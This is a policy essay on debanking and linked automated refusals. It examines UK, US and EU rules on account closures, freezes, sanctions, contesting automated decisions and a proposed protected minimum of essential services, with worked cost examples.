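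A flag is also easier to correct if the person knows why it exists. British payment firms that close an account must now give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months, explain the reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and tell the customer how to complain. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) applies these duties only to contracts that began on or after 28 April 2026, so customers with older contracts still have the earlier, weaker protection.

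The notice rule does not cover account freezes, and its exceptions for closures are wide. A bank does not have to give notice if it cannot complete the checks that money-laundering law requires, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use the account for a serious crime. An earlier draft would have required the bank to believe this, but firms objected that the standard was too hard to meet, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025). Since suspected crime is one of the most common reasons for closing an account, the rule gives the least protection to honest customers whom a bank wrongly suspects. It would do more for someone like Nigel Farage, whose bank acted mainly for commercial reasons.

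The Treasury expects the change to cost payment firms £76.1 million over ten years, mostly for updating their procedures and systems. It put no monetary value on the benefits, which it described as a better experience for customers and a "minor to negligible" boost to confidence. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's cost estimates, reports a net value of minus £57.3 million, which is negative because only the costs were valued in pounds. It is too early to know whether the rule works, because no closure with 90 days' notice could take effect before 27 July 2026. The regulations do not require a review.

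American banks may explain account closures but do not have to. They file secret reports of suspicious activity with FinCEN, a Treasury bureau. In September 2026, FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that this secrecy does not cover the underlying facts. A bank can tell a customer that it suspects fraud in a particular transaction, or that a closure may be related to such a suspicion (Consumer Finance Monitor, *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures*, 2026). But FinCEN says the clarification creates no new duties. In *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* (2026), Pratt argues that explanations should be mandatory.

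FinCEN has also tried to reduce unnecessary reports. Banks may have dropped customers because they expected to have to close accounts after several reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. This is a feedback loop within a single bank, in which each report makes a closure more likely even if none leads to a criminal charge.

American banks are getting more encouragement to share flags. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* describes a FinCEN fact sheet that lists what banks may share, from IP addresses to suspicious patterns of behaviour. A former government lawyer points out that no court has tested whether the legal protection for such sharing covers fraud. If banks share flags instantly but still don't have to explain them, a second bank could refuse a customer before the first has told the customer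 anything.

### Blocking another country's list

A European bank that closes a sanctioned judge's account is acting on a flag that no European authority issued. The EU has had a law for such cases, the blocking statute, since 1996. *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq, explains that the statute forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with foreign laws listed in its annex. The American order against the International Criminal Court is not in the annex, but the European Commission could add it.

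Pressure to use the statute grew after the United States sanctioned the court itself on 9 October 2026. The chairs of five European Parliament bodies called on the Commission to act, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026). The Coalition for the International Criminal Court argues in its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) that banks, insurers and technology companies that serve the court now risk American penalties. On 9 November, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort, and the Commission had set no date for using it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

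The American licence that lets companies maintain or wind down their dealings with the court expires on 7 April 2027. *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) describes how the State Department has presented the time until then as a chance for the court's member countries to make progress on American concerns. Waiting leaves room for a negotiated solution, but companies have to plan for the deadline, and without the statute they have little legal reason to keep serving the court. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) recommends that the Commission act before the licence expires.

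The statute's record is weak. In 2018 the EU added America's renewed sanctions on Iran to the annex, but many large European companies left Iran anyway. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, cut off the phone lines of an Iranian bank's German branch. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying an American law listed in the annex, it must prove that it wasn't.

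The statute's effect depends on enforcement. In the earlier example, keeping a judge's account cost a bank a net €800 a year because the bank risked losing its American business. If the EU fined banks €50,000 for closing such accounts but caught only 1% of the banks that did so, the average penalty for closing one would be €500, and the bank would still close the account. If the EU caught 2%, the average penalty would be €1,000, and the bank would keep the judge as a customer.

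The statute might secure Prost's Dutch bank account. It would also bind Amazon's and Google's EU-incorporated subsidiaries, which would then have to break either European or American law. It would not release euros that an American bank's London branch is holding.

### Making people less dependent on one bank

EU law gives anyone legally resident in the EU the right to a basic payment account, even without a fixed address. A bank must decide within ten business days and may refuse only on limited grounds, such as a conflict with money-laundering rules. The Riksbank's *More people should have access to a payment account* (2026) points out that in Sweden the basic functions do not include BankID or the payment app Swish. The right would give Karin somewhere to receive her wages but no way to log in to the grocer.

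European guidelines tell banks to consider milder measures, such as payment limits or closer monitoring, before they refuse or close an account. In *There must be payment methods for everyone* (March 2026), the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, urged banks always to do so. The government had asked Finansinspektionen, the financial supervisor, for guidance on cases where the right to an account conflicts with money-laundering rules, but the supervisor had not yet issued it. Finansinspektionen goes further in *Protect consumers’ access to payment accounts*, where it supports a legal duty to consider a limited account.

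As Sweden's fraud figures suggested, milder measures can also reduce fraud. Police recorded a 40% fall in criminals' proceeds from phone scams between 2023 and 2024, and the Swedish bankers' association, Bankföreningen (also known as Finance Sweden), attributes part of that fall to payment limits. It also reports that stricter checks when banks issue a BankID ended unauthorised transactions at that stage. Neither measure shuts a customer out of an account. But scammers adapted, and more began visiting victims at home.

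In Sweden, a bank that has to warn a customer before closing an account gives two months' notice, but the disputes board often takes six months to hear an appeal. The customer can therefore spend four months without the account even if the appeal succeeds. A committee of Sweden's Payments Council wants the board to decide within two months. Requiring the bank to keep a limited account open until the board decides would also avoid that gap, without rushing the board, but guilty customers would keep an account for longer too.

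A login that does not come from a bank would break another dependency. By the end of December 2026, every EU country has to offer at least one digital identity wallet, an app with which people can prove who they are. About a year later, all but the smallest companies in sectors such as banking and energy will have to accept it wherever the law or a contract requires a secure login. In the notation of the account access graph, Karin could then log in with

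BankID OR state wallet

and her bank could block the first without disabling the second. If the state wallet replaced BankID instead, she would only have exchanged one dependency for another, this time on an authority that can also fine her and tax her. EU law therefore makes the wallet voluntary and requires services to keep other ways of logging in.

People can pay in cash without a login, but only at places that accept it. The number of ways to pay a bill over the counter in Sweden has fallen by 80% in five years. The Riksbank suggests that public authorities use existing funds to buy such services from companies, and perhaps later provide a basic version themselves throughout the country. Few people would use these counters in an ordinary week, so each payment would be expensive to process. The counters would be most valuable to people whose other ways of paying had failed.

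### Making refusals less alike

Regulators can cause correlated decisions. If a regulator tells banks that serving gun shops could damage their reputations, every bank it supervises has the same reason to refuse them. A rule that took effect on 9 June 2026 bars two American regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, from criticising a bank over its reputation or encouraging it to close an account because of a customer's political or religious views. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

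The agencies explain in the Federal Register (2026) that their reputation ratings did not help predict which banks would fail. Opponents of the rule replied that a bad reputation can ruin a bank and cited the failures of spring 2023. The agencies answered that customers had lost confidence in those banks' finances. The rule "only constrains agency action", so a bank that dislikes gun shops may still turn them away, though banks are more likely to differ from one another when no regulator is pushing them.

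The OCC has since gone further in its criticism of banks, reporting in October 2026 that the nine largest it oversees had turned away individuals as well as businesses, in some cases because of their views, according to Compliance Week's *OCC report on ‘debanking’ at nine largest US banks* (2026). Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) says that banking experts saw political motives in the report. The consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, has promised action, but Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that this could exceed its legal authority.

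A more radical safeguard is to make decisions partly random. Creel and Hellman proposed in 2022 that companies using the same algorithm could add some randomness, so that its quirks would not exclude the same people everywhere. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 for allocating scarce resources partly by lottery when the predictions behind the decisions are uncertain. Several people may have a claim to the same job or loan, and a lottery gives each a chance instead of letting a tiny difference in scores decide.

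For bank accounts, which are not scarce, the effect is different. Suppose three banks use the same score, and 1,000 applicants are so close to the threshold that the score says nothing useful about them. One hundred of them are fraudsters. A fixed threshold through the middle of this group shuts 500 people out of all three banks. If each bank tosses a coin for every borderline applicant instead, the number whom all three refuse is

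1,000 × 0.5³ = 125

and 375 more people get an account, of whom about 37 are fraudsters. But the banks could get the same totals by lowering the threshold until only 125 people fell below it. What the coin adds is that it does not refuse the same people every year. It also works as an experiment, because a bank that accepts some doubtful customers by chance can learn how many were honest.

Unlike better thresholds, random decisions would leave a customer refused by a bank with nothing to correct, because the bank could give a specific reason but that reason would be a random draw. Banks would also have to stop fraudsters from applying repeatedly until they were accepted by chance.

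Opening more routes avoids both problems. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues favour this approach, which they call algorithmic pluralism. They argue that if one test controls access to too much, society should create other ways past it. A Swedish bank that normally asks for a year of account statements could accept tax records and an employer's letter from someone who had no account that year. This would have broken the loop for the caller whom a bank turned away for lack of statements. The bank would pay for extra staff time, and criminals would have more kinds of documents to forge.

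### Rights to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions if, for example, a contract requires it or the person consents, but then the person can ask for a human review and contest the outcome.

SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated credit scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This matters for shared flags because a person can challenge the score at its source instead of contesting each refusal. In 2025, in an Austrian case about a phone company that had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of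 how a company used their data.

Human review costs money and may change nothing if the reviewer simply approves what the software recommends, as Uber's reviewers seem to have done in the Amsterdam case. The right may also become narrower. The Commission has proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision, but the data law package that includes this proposal is still under negotiation.

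The EU's AI Act comes closest to a ban on using one part of a person's life against them in another. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that score people on their behaviour or personality over time if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban could apply if a car would not start because an AI system had given its owner a poor score for returning clothes. But it covers only scoring by AI systems, so it might not cover a simple rule such as "lock the heating of anyone with a fraud marker". Lenders can still score borrowers on relevant financial data.

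The Digital Services Act requires companies that store users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their rules. Larger online platforms must also let users appeal, and cannot leave the decision to software alone. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision does not bind the platform. These appeal rights apply to services that spread content to the public. Mark's photos were in private storage, so a European in his position would have a right to reasons but might not have a right to this kind of appeal.

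The Platform Work Directive gives couriers and drivers stronger rights. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so nobody yet knows how well it works. Requiring a human decision could delay the removal of a dangerous driver, so it will be important for platforms to have reviewers available at night and at weekends.

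### Why the rules miss the combined effect

Nearly all of these rules judge one decision by one organisation. If all of them had applied to Karin, they would have done little for her during the week of the freeze:

| Rule | Would it have helped Karin? |
|---|---|
| 90 days' notice and a reason | No, the bank froze her account but did not close it |
| Basic payment account | Hardly, a new account takes days and comes without a login |
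| Human review under Article 22 | Perhaps for the freeze, doubtful for the grocer |
| AI Act's ban on social scoring | No, each company used data from its own dealings with her |
| Digital Services Act | No, the grocer was not reacting to anything she had posted |
| Platform Work Directive | No, she does not work for a platform |

These laws assess each decision separately, so they can miss a series of minor decisions that together cause serious harm. Suspending a grocery account hardly affects most customers, so a court might find that it falls short of the "similarly significant" effect that Article 22 requires. The suspension was serious for Karin only because her bank had already blocked her card, which the grocer had no duty to consider.

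It would be cheaper to leave minor decisions alone and intervene when somebody is about to lose something essential than to lower the threshold for every decision. If a grocer needed a person to review every cancelled order, all its customers would pay for it, although very few of them would be in Karin's position.

### A protected minimum

A protected minimum would guarantee everyone a few services, even when a combination of refusals would otherwise remove them. Similar protections already exist for money. A debtor in Germany can convert a bank account into one that protects a basic sum of more than €1,500 a month from creditors. Even under the UN's al-Qaida sanctions, a country could release frozen money for food, rent, medicine and utility bills after notifying the responsible committee.

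A fraud freeze could have a similar exception. Suppose Karin's frozen account could still spend £100 a week at food shops and with her energy supplier. If there is a 5% chance that a thief controls the account, the expected loss is

£100 × 0.05 = £5 a week

compared with £120 for the payment to the carpenter. The real loss would probably be smaller, since few thieves want to top up somebody else's gas meter. The exception is harder to justify if the account contains money stolen from a pensioner, because the suspect would then be buying groceries with it. A fund paid for by the banks could reimburse the pensioner, and £100 a week would limit what it had to pay.

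The minimum must also include a way to use the money. An exception Karin could reach only through her internet bank would be useless, so the bank would have to keep her card working in those shops or let her withdraw the money at a branch. People refused by every bank would need one that had to accept them. The hardest case is a foreign sanction, because a European government can guarantee a judge a bank account but cannot make an American company process the judge's payments.

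### One body with power over several companies

Someone could instead have the power to suspend several restrictions at once. England and Wales have had a scheme like this for debts, called Breathing Space, since 2021. A debt adviser enters a person's debts in one register, and most creditors must then stop enforcing those debts and adding interest for 60 days, so the person does not have to persuade each creditor separately. The scheme covers only debts, so it does not lift a frozen account, a blocked login or a platform ban.

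Sweden's disputes board, ARN, hears complaints about banks, shops and energy suppliers, but it treats each dispute separately and can only issue recommendations. If it could issue a binding order within a day, it might require Karin's supplier to keep the gas on, the grocer to accept cash on delivery, and the bank to allow essential payments until the bank finished its check. The order would expire after two weeks, and any of the companies could object.

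Such a body should restore essential functions instead of cancelling every restriction. In Mark's case, it could have ordered Google to keep forwarding security codes to him while his photo storage remained closed. It should not be able to let a driver accused of assault carry passengers again before anyone has investigated, but it might arrange for the driver to delay a loan payment.

A body with the power to restore everything could also refuse to do so. On Pettit's account, this would expose people to domination by the body itself unless it had deadlines, gave reasons and faced appeals. If landlords or lenders could find out who had applied to it, an application would become another flag shared between systems.

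### Secrecy and fraud

Banks often cannot say why they have frozen an account. In Britain, a bank employee who reveals that the bank has reported a customer can go to prison for up to two years if the disclosure is likely to damage an investigation. A law could partly solve this problem by letting banks show their evidence to a reviewing body in confidence. Karin would not learn the details, but somebody independent would have checked whether the evidence justified leaving her without heating.

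If banks explained every freeze except those they had reported, customers who got no explanation would know that the police might be looking at them. A money launderer could then move the rest of the money. An automatic minimum, which lets every frozen account make the same essential payments, has an advantage over special treatment for people who seem innocent, because a criminal can't learn from those payments what the bank suspects.

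Banks also need a reason to finish their checks quickly. India will make lenders pay for each hour that they wrongly keep a phone locked, and a similar rule could apply to frozen accounts. Suppose Karin's bank owed honest customers £20 a day, on top of the £10 that it spends on checking a payment. With a 95% chance that she was honest, a three-day freeze would cost it

£10 + 3 × 0.95 × £20 = £67

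on average. That is still less than the £120 it would expect to lose by letting the payment through, but finishing the check two days earlier would save it £38. A flat payment would be too small for someone who had lost her heating and too large for someone with three other accounts, so it would work best alongside a protected minimum.
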